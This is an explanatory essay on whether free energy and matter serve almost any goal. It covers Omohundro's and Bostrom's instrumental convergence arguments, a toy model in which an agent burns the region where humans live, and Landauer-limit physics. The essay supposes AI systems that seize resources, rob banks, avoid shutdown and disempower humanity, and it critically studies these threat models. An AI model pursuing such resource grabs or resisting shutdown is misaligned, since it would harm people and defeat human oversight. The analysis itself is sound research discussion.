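# Free energy and matter as resources for almost any goal

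## The claim that raw resources serve almost any goal

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that picks its actions to bring about some outcome. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. Some instrumental goals help with so many different final goals that writers on the subject call them convergent. Two examples are staying in working order, since a machine can do little to achieve its goal once it is switched off, and gathering raw resources. The resources usually listed are free energy (roughly, energy that can still do work), matter, space and time, and often computation. The argument is that a capable enough agent could turn these into nearly anything, so a chess-playing machine and a theorem-proving machine would both have reason to want the same sunlight and metal.

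In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro named four basic resources: space, time, free energy and matter. He argued that AI systems will want them because "for almost all goals" a system with more of them can do better. In the paper behind the lecture, *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called such wants drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot's only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. It needs computing power to search for moves and would gain from money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Omohundro hedged the claim in this version, writing that "most" goals require physical and computational resources and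 that more of them "usually" brings better outcomes.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He considers a reason to doubt that acquiring resources is one of these goals. People accumulate wealth far beyond their bodily needs, largely to gain status, mates and friends. A superintelligence with no society around it might want none of these, and might seek only the computing power it needs to run its own mind.

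Bostrom thinks this inference is entirely unwarranted. A resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it, and therefore on technology. He lists time, space and matter as basic resources, and counts matter as one form of free energy. With mature technology, meaning that agents can easily build whatever physics permits, such resources "could be processed to serve almost any goal". An agent could convert them into living things, run its own mind faster and for longer, or build backups and defences, and such projects could easily use up more than one planet. Resources would also become easier to acquire. Once an agent can build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that copies itself, a single successful launch is enough to gradually settle much of the observable universe, so even resources of marginal value are worth collecting.

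He also says that acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that cannot collect and convert them efficiently, or for one whose rivals got to them first. With those limits, the 2012 claim concerns an agent that has technology nobody yet has and no serious competitor, which makes it much narrower than "almost any goal" sounds.

### Energy, entropy and work

No process destroys energy, but the capacity to use it runs out. Two tanks of water illustrate the difference.

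Suppose two insulated tanks each hold 100 kilograms of water, one at 80 °C and the other at 20 °C. An ideal engine running between them could deliver about 1.2 megajoules of work before their temperatures met, enough to lift a one-tonne car some 120 metres. Mixing the water instead would produce 200 kilograms at 50 °C. The 12.6 megajoules lost by the hot water would now be in the water that used to be cold, but no engine could get work out of the lukewarm water by itself, because a heat engine needs a temperature difference and none would remain.

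Physicists keep account of this loss with entropy. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger (1944), in *What is Life?*, gave two ways to compute it. In the older one, a body's entropy rises by each small portion of heat it receives, divided by the body's absolute temperature at that moment. The same joule therefore counts for more in cold water than in hot. When heat passes from the hot tank to the cold one, the cold tank gains more entropy than the hot tank loses, and for these tanks the net rise is about 3.6 kilojoules per kelvin. The other way is statistical. Entropy equals k log D, where k is Boltzmann's constant and D measures disorder: in modern terms, the number of microscopic arrangements that fit what an observer knows of the body. A logarithm can count doublings, so entropy also comes in bits, and mixing the tanks adds roughly 4 × 10²⁶ of them. (The Landauer limit, the least work needed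 to erase one bit, rests on the same equivalence.)

Negentropy is the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and its current entropy. How much of it a quantity of water contains depends on which processes its owner can run. Counting only heat flows, the two separate tanks have 3.6 kilojoules per kelvin of negentropy and the mixture has none. The hydrogen nuclei in the water are a further store for anyone able to fuse them, which is one reason Bostrom can list matter among the forms of free energy.

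The work available also depends on the surroundings. Beside a large lake at 20 °C, the lukewarm water is useful again because an engine can use the lake as its cold side. Such a lake is a heat bath, which absorbs heat without noticeably changing temperature. The hot tank is a reservoir, a limited store that runs down with use. With the lake, the separate tanks can yield about 2.3 megajoules of work and the mixture about 1.2, so mixing them wastes nearly half. Once the water has cooled to the lake's temperature, it can yield no more work. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, made it an axiom in *On a Universal Tendency in Nature to the Dissipation of Mechanical Energy* that no lifeless engine can get work from matter by cooling it below the temperature of the coldest thing around it. Free energy is thus the part of a system's energy that can do work in surroundings at a given temperature, and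 a figure for it means little without that temperature.

Ludwig Boltzmann, one of the founders of statistical physics, argued in an 1886 lecture that living things compete for free energy and not for energy as such. Today in Science History quotes an English wording from a 1922 paper by Alfred Lotka: "available energy is the main object at stake in the struggle for existence". A fuller translation refers to entropy at this point. Boltzmann argued that organisms fight over what the flow of energy from the hot Sun to the cold Earth makes available. They do not fight over raw materials, because air, water and soil supply enough for all, or over energy itself, because every body contains it as heat that nobody can convert. Omohundro, by contrast, counts matter among the basic resources.

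Schrödinger made the point famous by writing that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". Physicists objected to the phrase, and in a later note he explained that he would have written about free energy for them, but feared that lay readers would hear only the word "energy". In the same note he conceded a better objection from his colleague F. Simon, that the theory could not explain why people eat food and not charcoal. Schrödinger admitted that coal, together with the oxygen to burn it, is also in a highly ordered state. It can do plenty of work, but nobody can live on it because human metabolism does not burn coal.

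The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote in 1974 that many physical materials are useless at present costs and with present techniques and demand, but that this may change tomorrow (reprinted in *Quotation of the Day*, DBx 2024). Bostrom's condition of mature technology removes this difficulty by assuming an agent that can already use raw materials such as coal.

### What makes something a currency

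People who think free energy can be converted into almost anything treat it much as economists treat money, which nearly everyone accepts, which trades for other things at a fairly steady rate, and which keeps its value in storage.

The acceptance of a physical resource depends on how many processes can run on it. Electricity is widely accepted because the same joule can drive a motor, a lamp, a furnace or a processor. The conversion rate, meaning how much of one thing an agent gets for a unit of another, depends on the direction of conversion. A joule of work makes a joule of heat anywhere, but the engine must draw about 13 megajoules of heat from the hot tank to deliver 1.2 megajoules of work. The rate also depends on technique. An earlier paper on self-improving systems by Omohundro (2007) lists atomically precise structures and reversible computation (computing that discards no information)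 among the results of a drive towards efficiency, and both get more out of the same joule.

The basic resources differ widely in how well they can be stored. A tank of hot water loses its value in days and a charged battery over months or years, while hydrogen keeps for billions of years unless something ignites it. Space doesn't degrade, but it can't be moved. Time can't be stored at all, so an agent that idles for a day can't use that day later.

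### Four readings of the claim

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the whole appeal to instrumental convergence and asks what exactly the thesis is. The same question applies to the narrower claim about resources, because "resources serve almost any goal" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The mildest reading is that an agent with more resources can better achieve its goals. This is true of an agent that wants to compute decimals of pi, but not of one whose final goal is to use as few resources as possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out a small related theorem. Let Π₁ be the set of plans open to an agent now and Π₂ a larger set that contains all of Π₁. If every old plan keeps its value and is no harder to carry out, then the best expected value attainable in Π₂ is at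 least as high as the best in Π₁, because the agent can always continue with its old plan. The theorem doesn't cover the time it takes to acquire resources or the reactions this may provoke from other people. It also doesn't cover the agent that wants to use few resources, since acquiring more already makes the outcome worse for that agent.

Saying that resources serve "almost any goal" also requires a way of counting goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) offers one for power in general, and he treats resources as a form of power. He describes a final goal by a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and imagines drawing that function at random. The draw must be symmetric, so that swapping the numbers between outcomes leaves the probability unchanged, and it must not rule out any region of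 possible functions in advance. An instrumental goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with such a random final goal would more likely than not pursue it. Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal contains "at least an element of truth" but may predict little, because without knowing an agent's final goal one often cannot say which of two options gives it more power. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. The random draw represents ignorance about an agent's goal, but engineers do not choose goals at random, so what holds for "most goals" in this sense may not hold for most of the goals that machines will actually have.

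A stronger version of the claim is that resources are exchangeable, so an agent short of one kind can use another instead. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, note that the theory of computational complexity rests on a trade-off between computer time and memory space, and they investigate energy, entropy and free energy as further resources of computation. An agent that wants decimals of pi can therefore get them faster by using more metal to build more processors. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", a rational system would use this flexibility to shift resources among its parts until one more unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. But no amount of energy or matter would let an agent get an answer within fifteen years from a planet ten light-years away, because the signal needs twenty years for the round trip.

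The claim might instead mean that an agent with enough resources needs nothing else. This is nearly true of a paperclip maximiser with mature technology, but that technology requires know-how, which is on neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a broader list that includes information, tools and human cooperation. Cooperation is a difficult case because other resources can't always secure it. An agent that wants a certain person to freely forgive it can pay for flattery, force the person to say the words, or build a replica of the person that says them, but none of these would amount to that person freely forgiving it.

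The reading of the claim that has caused the most alarm is that every further unit of resources still helps. This holds for an agent computing the decimals of pi, which never end. It seems to fail for an agent that wants to boil one kettle of water, and the theorem about larger sets of plans doesn't show otherwise, because it allows the best value to stay the same. Bostrom argues that even modest goals can absorb endless resources. An agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips, or that cares about a single planet, could keep using resources on checks and defences, with returns that diminish steeply but never reach zero. His paperclip case assumes that acquiring more resources has no relevant drawback for the agent. If each further check has even a small drawback, the benefit of checking again will eventually be smaller than that drawback, and the agent does better to stop.

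## A toy universe in which an agent burns what it does not care about

Omohundro and Bostrom made their case in prose. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put part of it into a mathematical model. Both worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They asked whether an agent with no preferences about some part of the universe, such as the part where people live, would leave that part alone. The physicist Frank Tipler, whom they cite, had claimed that powerful machines would ignore humanity because resources are abundant. In the model, the agent usually doesn't leave the region alone, but this result depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss in the prose version.

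### Regions and a shared pool

The model splits the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in some state sᵢ and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for it. A fixed rule, Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ), then gives the region's next state. This rule doesn't depend on what happens in other regions, so regions can't disturb each other directly. The agent acts for as many steps as it likes and then halts.

Regions affect each other through resources. At each step, the agent can allot items from its pool of resources to regions, but it can't allot the same item to two regions at once. The resources it allots to a region determine which actions it can take there. Each region then returns some resources, possibly more or fewer than the agent put in, and these go back into the pool with whatever the agent held back. A resource can be energy, metal, or a technology, which the model represents as an item the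 agent must hold before it can turn certain resources into others. The model therefore includes know-how, which was missing from Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists.

The agent's final goal is a utility function that adds up over regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Only the universe's final state counts. The agent picks the best strategy, meaning the sequence of allotments and actions whose final state has the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ gives every state of that region the same number. Such an agent acts in region i only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

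### Cheap lunches and three theorems

An action is null if it returns nothing beyond what the agent put in. A cheap lunch is a series of actions in one region, each of which returns everything the agent put in and at least one of which returns something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs nothing from the pool to start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the cheap lunch with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Because the formal definition requires every step to return all that went in, a solar panel qualifies only if one step covers both building it and recovering the energy.

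Suppose an agent is indifferent to region i, and one of its best strategies, b, leaves enough spare resources for a cheap lunch there. Theorem 1 states that at least one best strategy then takes new resources from region i. To prove this, suppose b takes nothing from the region, and let b′ be the same strategy with its actions there replaced by the lunch. The lunch uses only resources that b wasn't using in other regions and returns them all, so those regions end in the same states as before. Since the agent doesn't care how region i ends, U(b′) = U(b), and b′ is also a best strategy. The same argument works for a free lunch whatever b is, because a free lunch needs no spare resources. So far, the agent is indifferent between taking the lunch and leaving it.

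An agent that is indifferent to region i has a reason to take resources from it when they are useful somewhere the agent cares about. Let u be the highest utility it can reach in the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose there is a plan b for those regions with U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch in region i can supply the resources that b needs without interfering with it. By Theorem 2, every best strategy for the agent then takes something from region i. To prove this, let v be the value the agent assigns to region i, which is the same whatever state the region is in. Using the cheap lunch to carry out b yields U(b) + v, while a strategy that takes nothing from the region yields at most u + v, which is less.

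Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about region i. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best and worst states. Taking resources from the region can lower the agent's utility there by at most Δ, so if U(b) > u + Δ, every best strategy still takes some.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe this last theorem as a "partial confirmation" of Omohundro's thesis, and they don't claim that the mathematics is difficult or surprising. But the theorems are weaker than their opening claim that rational agents will "tend to seize all available resources". A strategy satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 2 if it takes one new item from region i, once. An agent could do that by putting up a solar panel in someone's desert or buying a tonne of copper at the market price. To show an agent taking everything in a region, they turn to a more specific universe.

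### The Bit Universe

In the Bit Universe, every region is a row of m cells, each holding either an ordered bit (0 or 1) or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one ordered bit in each region, which permanently turns the bit into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also spend a unit to flip an ordered bit. Burning a bit is a little like running an engine between the two tanks of water, since it uses up a difference that the agent can't get back. Utility is the weighted number of 1s at the end, where each 1 in region i counts for wᵢ ≥ 0.

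Suppose there are two regions of four cells each. Region h holds four 1s and has weight 0, so the agent is indifferent to it. Region a holds four 0s and has weight 1. If the agent burns all of h, it gets four units of energy and can set all four bits in a to 1, for a utility of 4. If it leaves h alone, it can only burn cells in a. It can burn two of the 0s and use the energy to set the other two to 1, for a utility of 2.

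In Theorem 2's terms, u = 2 and U(b) = 4, so every best strategy takes something from h. Here every best strategy takes all of it, because with three units from h the agent could get only three 1s.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a general version. Suppose h is the only region with weight 0, and the other regions start with at least m zeros between them. Then every best strategy burns all the bits in h, or all but one. Suppose a strategy leaves two bits of h unburned. If a 0 remains in some other region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to set that 0 to 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned at least one bit outside h. It could instead have kept the bit outside h and burned one of the two in h, then burned the second to set the kept bit to 1 if it wasn't already. The strategy can be improved in both cases, so it isn't a best one.

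The example also shows how much the agent would have to care about h to spare it. Suppose each 1 in a has weight 1 and each 1 in h has weight w. Burning two 1s in h releases two units of energy, which give the agent one more 1 in a. One unit replaces the energy from a bit that the agent would otherwise have burned, and the other sets that bit to 1. The agent therefore gains 1 and loses 2w, so it burns all of h if w is below ½ and none of it if w is above ½.

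According to the paper, the agent doesn't leave h alone, whatever the agent's values are. This is correct if h initially contains several 0s, because the agent will burn them or turn them into 1s. But an agent that already likes h as it is may have no reason to interfere.

The region h stands for the place where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, so the residents are unlikely to be satisfied whether the agent burns their region or fills it with 1s.

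### Exchangeability is an assumption

The agent burns h because energy released in h can do work in a. The rules put all energy into a shared pool, so none is lost or used up in moving it from h to a.

Suppose energy could be used only in the region that released it. Burning h would then let the agent flip bits only in h, which it doesn't care about, and the best it could do in a would be 2 whether it touched h or not. It might still burn h, as Theorem 1 allows, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

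Or suppose energy can travel but half of it is lost on the way, so the four units from h arrive as two. The agent burns one of the 0s in a to get a third unit, sets the remaining three to 1, and ends with a utility of 3. It still has a reason to burn h, but the gain is half what it was.

The general model allows both of these changes. An agent's actions in a region depend on which resources it has allotted there, so one could define a type of energy that makes actions possible only in h. All three theorems would still be true, but Theorem 2 would not apply to the example, because h would no longer supply anything that a better plan for region a could use. The theorem assumes that resources taken from one region make a better result possible in another, which means assuming that resources are exchangeable, at least between places. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also write this assumption into the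 rules of the Bit Universe, but they don't prove it, and a theorem of this type couldn't, because real losses in moving energy or matter depend on physics and engineering.

The agent in the Bit Universe also needs only one kind of resource, energy. Everything it wants takes one unit of energy per bit, so it never has to find out whether more metal could make up for a shortage of time. The exchangeable reading covers substitution between kinds of resource as well as between places, but the example doesn't test substitution between kinds.

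Tipler's point about abundance is also stronger in this universe than the paper allows. Suppose we add a third region, c, which has weight 0 and holds four 1s. The agent can now burn c, leave h alone and still reach a utility of 4. No plan does better, so Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that richer resources elsewhere wouldn't protect us, because the agent could take those and ours too. In this example, the agent has a reason to take both only if it has more 0s to set. With four more 0s in a region it values, it would burn both c and h. The reply therefore depends on how far accumulation goes, which is a separate question from whether resources help.

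### Other things the model leaves out

The model contains only one agent, so nobody in h resists it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can handle other agents only by assuming that the first can predict what will happen in the regions they occupy. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, adds the condition that the agent takes resources from regions it is indifferent to if they are more useful than what it uses up to extract them. In the example, a struggle that used up two of the four units from h would reduce the agent's result from 4 to 3. If it used up all four, the agent would do just as well to leave h alone. A real conflict might also damage the regions the agent values, which the model rules out by letting regions interact only through the pool.

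Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the resources needed to exploit the Earth would deter a superintelligent machine. Each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the average square metre holds about another 10⁸ joules in living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. They think a superintelligent machine could extract a surplus from this environment because people already have. But their figures don't include the resources needed to take this energy from people who object, and humanity got its surplus without facing a rival species of comparable ability. The agent in their paper trades as long as trade brings in more than force would, which they expect to no longer be the case once a machine is much more powerful than the whole human race.

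The agent also plans perfectly. Every action has one certain result, and the agent always finds the best strategy, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares say amounts to assuming that it is "more or less omniscient". A real machine might overlook actions that yield more resources than they use, or misjudge which actions do. They answer that a machine that only approximates a perfect planner would probably take the same resources if it could work out how. They admit that they can't tell from the model when a limited machine would start to behave this way.

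Adding up utility over regions excludes some ordinary goals, such as wanting two regions to match or wanting one's own region to be richer than its neighbour's, because these can't be expressed as a sum of separate scores. The model also can't represent an agent that objects to stealing as such, because only the final state counts. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. He therefore treats "this would help the agent" and "the agent will pursue this" as separate claims that need separate arguments. In the model, the second claim follows from the first because the agent is built to do whatever raises U.

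The model also takes the weights as given. Thorstad points out that designers could give h a high weight, and by the same reasoning the agent would then move resources into h from elsewhere. This would be a good answer if indifference were the only danger, but it is less reassuring about an agent that counts 1s, because a higher weight makes it care more about having 1s in h and no more about what the residents want. However, Thorstad is right that the theorems don't support the claim that a machine's preferences would be independent of human ones. That claim needs a separate argument, for which the paper mostly refers to other writers.

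### When more options help

Tarsney thinks that results with such specific assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. His own results assume much less. He defines a lottery as an assignment of probabilities to final outcomes, and an agent's position as the set of lotteries it could bring about. Let L₁ be the agent's current set and L₂ a larger set that includes all of L₁. As with larger sets of plans, the best value the agent can attain with L₂ is at least as high as with L₁.

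The larger set, L₂, guarantees a gain over the smaller set, L₁, only if the agent can start from any lottery in L₁, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still be inside L₂. In that case, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does strictly better with L₂ and would take some small risk to get it. Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power might have this effect. But he calls the connection tenuous, because assuming that such resources help an agent achieve any end at all involves "quite a bit of idealization". He adds that most real choices open some possibilities and close others.

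Burning h is a choice of that kind. Being able to burn h only adds to the agent's options, since it can always decline, but actually burning h removes every outcome in which h survives. Some outcomes are reachable only with h burned and others only with h intact. Neither set of outcomes includes the other, so we can't use the result about larger sets to rank the two positions. Burning h is a pure gain only for an agent that we already know doesn't care about h. In the Bit Universe, we know this because the weight is set to zero.

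The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, finds results of this type uninteresting because an ability that costs nothing is by definition never bad to have. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative. Theorems about free information and infinitely repeated games help people understand real cases that come close, even though information is almost never free and no game goes on forever.

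### Is the direction enough?

Defenders of the Benson-Tilsen and Soares model similarly argue that a simple model needn't predict how much an agent will take if it correctly shows which way the incentive points. MIRI considers simplicity an advantage because a model that assumes little about how an AI system works can guide safety research before anyone knows how such systems will be built. In an online discussion of the paper, *I was surprised that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven*, the first commenter objects to the word "proven", since instrumental convergence isn't a mathematical fact and a toy model can only exhibit something that resembles it. One still has to ask how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter nevertheless expects convergence to appear in a wide class of toy models and to matter in the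 real world.

In the altered examples, the incentive to burn h survives some changes but not others. Losing half the energy in transit halves the gain from burning h but doesn't remove the incentive, so the defenders' reply deals with that objection well. The reply fails if a struggle uses up everything h yields, or if the agent's weight for h is above ½, because the agent then has no incentive to burn h. Whether a real agent would be in one of those cases depends on facts about its goals and surroundings that the model takes as given. Even when there is an incentive to take resources, it may be weak, and Thorstad insists that a reason to acquire some power is much less than a reason to disempower humanity.

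## What it costs to erase one bit

The rules of the Bit Universe require one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1. In real physics, an agent that knows a bit is 0 can in principle change it to a 1 and back without expending any energy. It does have to expend energy to reset a bit whose value it doesn't know, because the bit ends up in the same state whether it started as 0 or 1, and the memory no longer records which it was. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this always takes a minimum amount of work, now called the Landauer limit. Experimenters have since approached the limit in several kinds of device, so erasing a bit is a good test of whether free energy behaves like a currency.

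### A box with one particle

Imagine a box in a room at temperature T that holds a single gas particle. A partition splits the box into equal halves. The particle stores one bit, which is 0 if the particle is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. Erasing the bit means getting the particle into the left half wherever it started.

One way to do this is to pull out the partition and slowly push in a piston from the right until it reaches the middle. The particle keeps hitting the piston, exerting an average pressure of kT/V in a volume V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up pressure times change in volume as the space shrinks by half gives kT ln 2 of work, or about 0.69 kT. The room absorbs this energy as heat, and the agent can then put the partition back.

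A better-designed machine couldn't erase the bit with less work. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) derives the limit from the second law of thermodynamics and the conservation of energy. Before the erasure, the particle was equally likely to be in either half. Afterwards it can be in only one, so the memory's entropy has fallen by k ln 2. Total entropy can't fall, so something else must gain at least that much. The machine can't gain it, because it must return to its initial state to be ready for the next bit. The entropy must therefore go to the room, and a room at temperature T gains k ln 2 of entropy only by absorbing at least kT ln 2 of heat. The particle has the same average energy at the end as at the start, so this heat must come from work the agent supplied.

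At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At 3 K it is a hundredth of that, which is why some writers think a civilization should wait for the universe to cool before it computes. At either temperature, the agent has to put one bit of entropy somewhere for each bit it erases.

The process also runs in reverse. If the agent knows that the particle is on the left, it can replace the partition with a piston and let the particle push it to the far wall, which turns kT ln 2 of the room's heat into work. The particle could then be anywhere in the box, so the bit is gone. This is the nearest thing in physics to burning an ordered bit in the Bit Universe, and it makes blank memory a kind of fuel. *The resource theory of informational nonequilibrium in thermodynamics* (Gour, Müller and colleagues, 2013) suggests that Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, may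 have been the first to propose that a blank memory tape can store work.

### Measuring the limit

For about half a century the argument rested on thought experiments, because nobody could measure such small amounts of work. Antoine Bérut and colleagues published the first test in 2012. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the design. A laser trap held a microscopic bead in one of two positions, separated by a barrier. The experimenters lowered the barrier, tilted the trap so that the bead drifted to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. A fast camera tracked the bead throughout. As they made the erasure slower, the average heat fell to kT ln 2.

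Some later experiments found a lower figure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the laboratory work, reports that erasing a bit can take less than kT ln 2 if the two places are unequal. The box with one particle suggests why making them unequal doesn't avoid the limit. Suppose the left side takes up two thirds of the box. Pushing the particle into the left side takes about 0.41 kT, but writing a 1 then takes another 0.69 kT, because the particle has to be squeezed into the right side, which is half the size. If half of the bits are 1s, erasing and rewriting takes about 0.75 kT of work on average, slightly more than in the symmetrical box.

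In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springy beam that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air at room temperature. A feedback loop controlled an electric force on the beam so that the beam behaved as if it had two resting positions about ten nanometres apart, separated by a barrier of 12.5 kT. To erase the bit, they brought the two positions together until the beam jumped freely between them, then moved it to the chosen side. The same group had earlier come within 1% of the Landauer limit with erasures lasting about a fifth of a second.

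Faster erasure costs more. When the beam has plenty of time to shed heat, the average work for an erasure of duration t is

W = kT (ln 2 + B/t)

A fit to simulations of the device gives a B of about 4.2 vibration periods. An erasure that lasts 20 periods, or 18 milliseconds, therefore requires about 0.90 kT of work, some 30% above the limit. The formula fails when an erasure lasts only a period or two, because the heat has no time to escape. At that speed, squeezing the memory into half its space doubles its temperature and takes at least kT of work on average. Barros and colleagues trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the beam at these speeds. The network's procedures failed in 0.1% to 1% of erasures, at speeds where the simple procedure no longer worked at all.

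For memories with strong friction, such as a bead in a liquid, theorists can calculate the least extra energy that erasure must dissipate for any given duration. *Experimentally achieving minimal dissipation via thermodynamically optimal transport* (2025) reports an experiment that reached this minimum by shifting the probabilities from the starting arrangement to the final one at a constant speed along the shortest path.

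These devices are far from a working computer, and the figures exclude the electricity for lasers, cameras and feedback, which is many orders of magnitude greater. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a DRAM cell, which is much closer to ordinary hardware. DRAM, the main working memory of most computers, stores each bit as charge on a capacitor behind a transistor. They erased their silicon cell 1,998 times at 300 K, detecting single electrons as they moved on and off it. The heat always exceeded the Landauer limit, even when the cell had as much time as it needed, and it increased as they made the erasure more reliable.

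Shimizu and colleagues traced the excess to the shape of the memory. The bead and the beam each have two stable positions, so they can hold a 0 or a 1 while in equilibrium with their surroundings. A DRAM capacitor has only one natural level of charge at a given voltage, and it holds a bit only because the transistor stops the charge from leaking away. When an erasure begins, the charge runs down to its natural level and gives off heat. The total heat was the same however fast the erasure ran, and adjusting the cell's two voltages can't prevent the loss. They expect the same problem in much of modern electronics, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. The Landauer limit applies to every device, but a particular design can have a higher minimum that slower erasure doesn't reduce.

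Physicists have also tested a more general relation between entropy and heat that covers processes other than erasure. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) suddenly separated two linked clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. They treated one stretch of the clouds as a system and the rest as its surroundings, and the changes in entropy and energy matched the theory. This is good evidence for the physics behind the limit, although the experiment did not involve erasing a bit.

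### Computing without erasing

If every step of a calculation erased a bit, the Landauer limit would cap how many steps a joule could power. Most ordinary logic gates discard information. An AND gate takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. But a gate can perform the same calculation while keeping its inputs, which lets it run backwards.

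That leaves the problem of what to do with the bits the computer has kept. Suppose a calculation has a million steps, each of which saves one bit that an ordinary gate would have dropped, and ends with a yes or no. Erasing the million saved bits would take as much free energy as dropping them along the way. In 1973 Bennett published a solution. The computer copies the answer into one blank bit and then runs the calculation backwards, which makes the saved bits blank again. Only the input and the answer remain, and the calculation has used up one blank bit, where an ordinary machine would have used up as many as a million. This method, called reversible computing, can in principle bring the free energy needed per step as close to zero as one likes.

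In practice, the agent still uses up negentropy. Answers that it wants to keep take up fresh memory, as Anders Sandberg and two co-authors point out in a paper that Bennett, Hanson and Riedel quote, and each blank bit is a bit of negentropy that the agent must have or make. Physical faults also flip bits at random. A computer can move these errors out of the calculation and into spare memory, but that memory then fills with random bits. Running the calculation backwards can't clear them because the calculation didn't produce them, so the agent has to erase them.

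Speed is the third cost. Bennett and colleagues point out that even the most realistic designs for reversible computers have a kind of friction, which falls in proportion as each step takes longer. Going slower helps only up to a point, because faults keep arriving in the meantime. If friction costs a/t per step and faults arrive at a rate r, a step that lasts t costs

a/t + rt

bits of negentropy. The cheapest duration is √(a/r), at which friction and faults cost the same. For instance, if friction uses up a thousandth of a bit in a one-microsecond step and faults add a hundred-thousandth of a bit per microsecond, the best step takes ten microseconds and costs 0.0002 bit. The agent could erase only one bit for the same price as 5,000 of these steps.

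So the amount of free energy a computation needs is not fixed. An agent with more time can use less, until taking even longer would lose more free energy to faults than it saves in friction. The agent's fault rate sets this minimum, and better hardware can lower that rate. The Bit Universe did not test this tradeoff between time and free energy.

### Paying with something other than energy

The derivation of the Landauer limit assumed that the unwanted entropy went into a room, which required releasing heat into the room as well. Putting the entropy elsewhere has different requirements. Bennett and colleagues give the general rule that erasing each bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, whatever the outside temperature.

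An engine running between the two tanks of water at 80 °C and 20 °C can power the erasing machine, which moves the entropy of the erased bits into the cooler tank. By the time the tanks reach the same temperature, the machine can have erased about 4 × 10²⁶ bits without any heat leaving the tanks. This is one bit for each bit of entropy that mixing the water would have created.

*Thermodynamic Recycling of Algorithmic Failure Branches* (2026) applies the idea to quantum computers, which constantly correct errors and must erase the records this produces. Some quantum algorithms fail part of the time, leaving the machine in a state that doesn't give the answer but is still far from equilibrium. On one of IBM's quantum processors, the experimenters used these states to help erase the error records and gave off less heat than the Landauer limit. This is consistent with the second law because the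 limit assumes surroundings in equilibrium, and the failed states supplied negentropy.

A bit can even be erased without using energy. *Information erasure without an energy cost* (Vaccaro and Barnett, 2010) describes a procedure that uses angular momentum instead. Electrons and some other particles have a built-in angular momentum called spin, which points either up or down along a chosen direction. Turning a spin from down to up takes one unit of angular momentum, written ħ. Such a particle can store a bit, with down as 0 and up as 1. Without a magnetic field, the two directions have the same energy, so changing the bit doesn't change the particle's energy.

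The agent also needs a reservoir of many such particles, most of them pointing down. Suppose one in five points up. The memory particle first swaps spin with the reservoir at random until it has a one in five chance of pointing up. The agent then takes a helper particle that points down and turns it up only if the memory particle is up. The two particles now point either both down or both up, states that differ by 2ħ, and after more swapping with the reservoir the chance that both are up drops to 1 in 17. A second helper lowers the chance to 1 in 65, and each further helper lowers it again. Turning up all the helpers takes about 0.28ħ on average. The whole erasure uses about 0.78ħ, including the average of 0.5ħ that an unknown memory particle carries, and no energy.

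A reservoir with as many particles up as down would be useless, because the memory particle would stay as random as before. The agent therefore still uses up negentropy, but in a form unrelated to heat.

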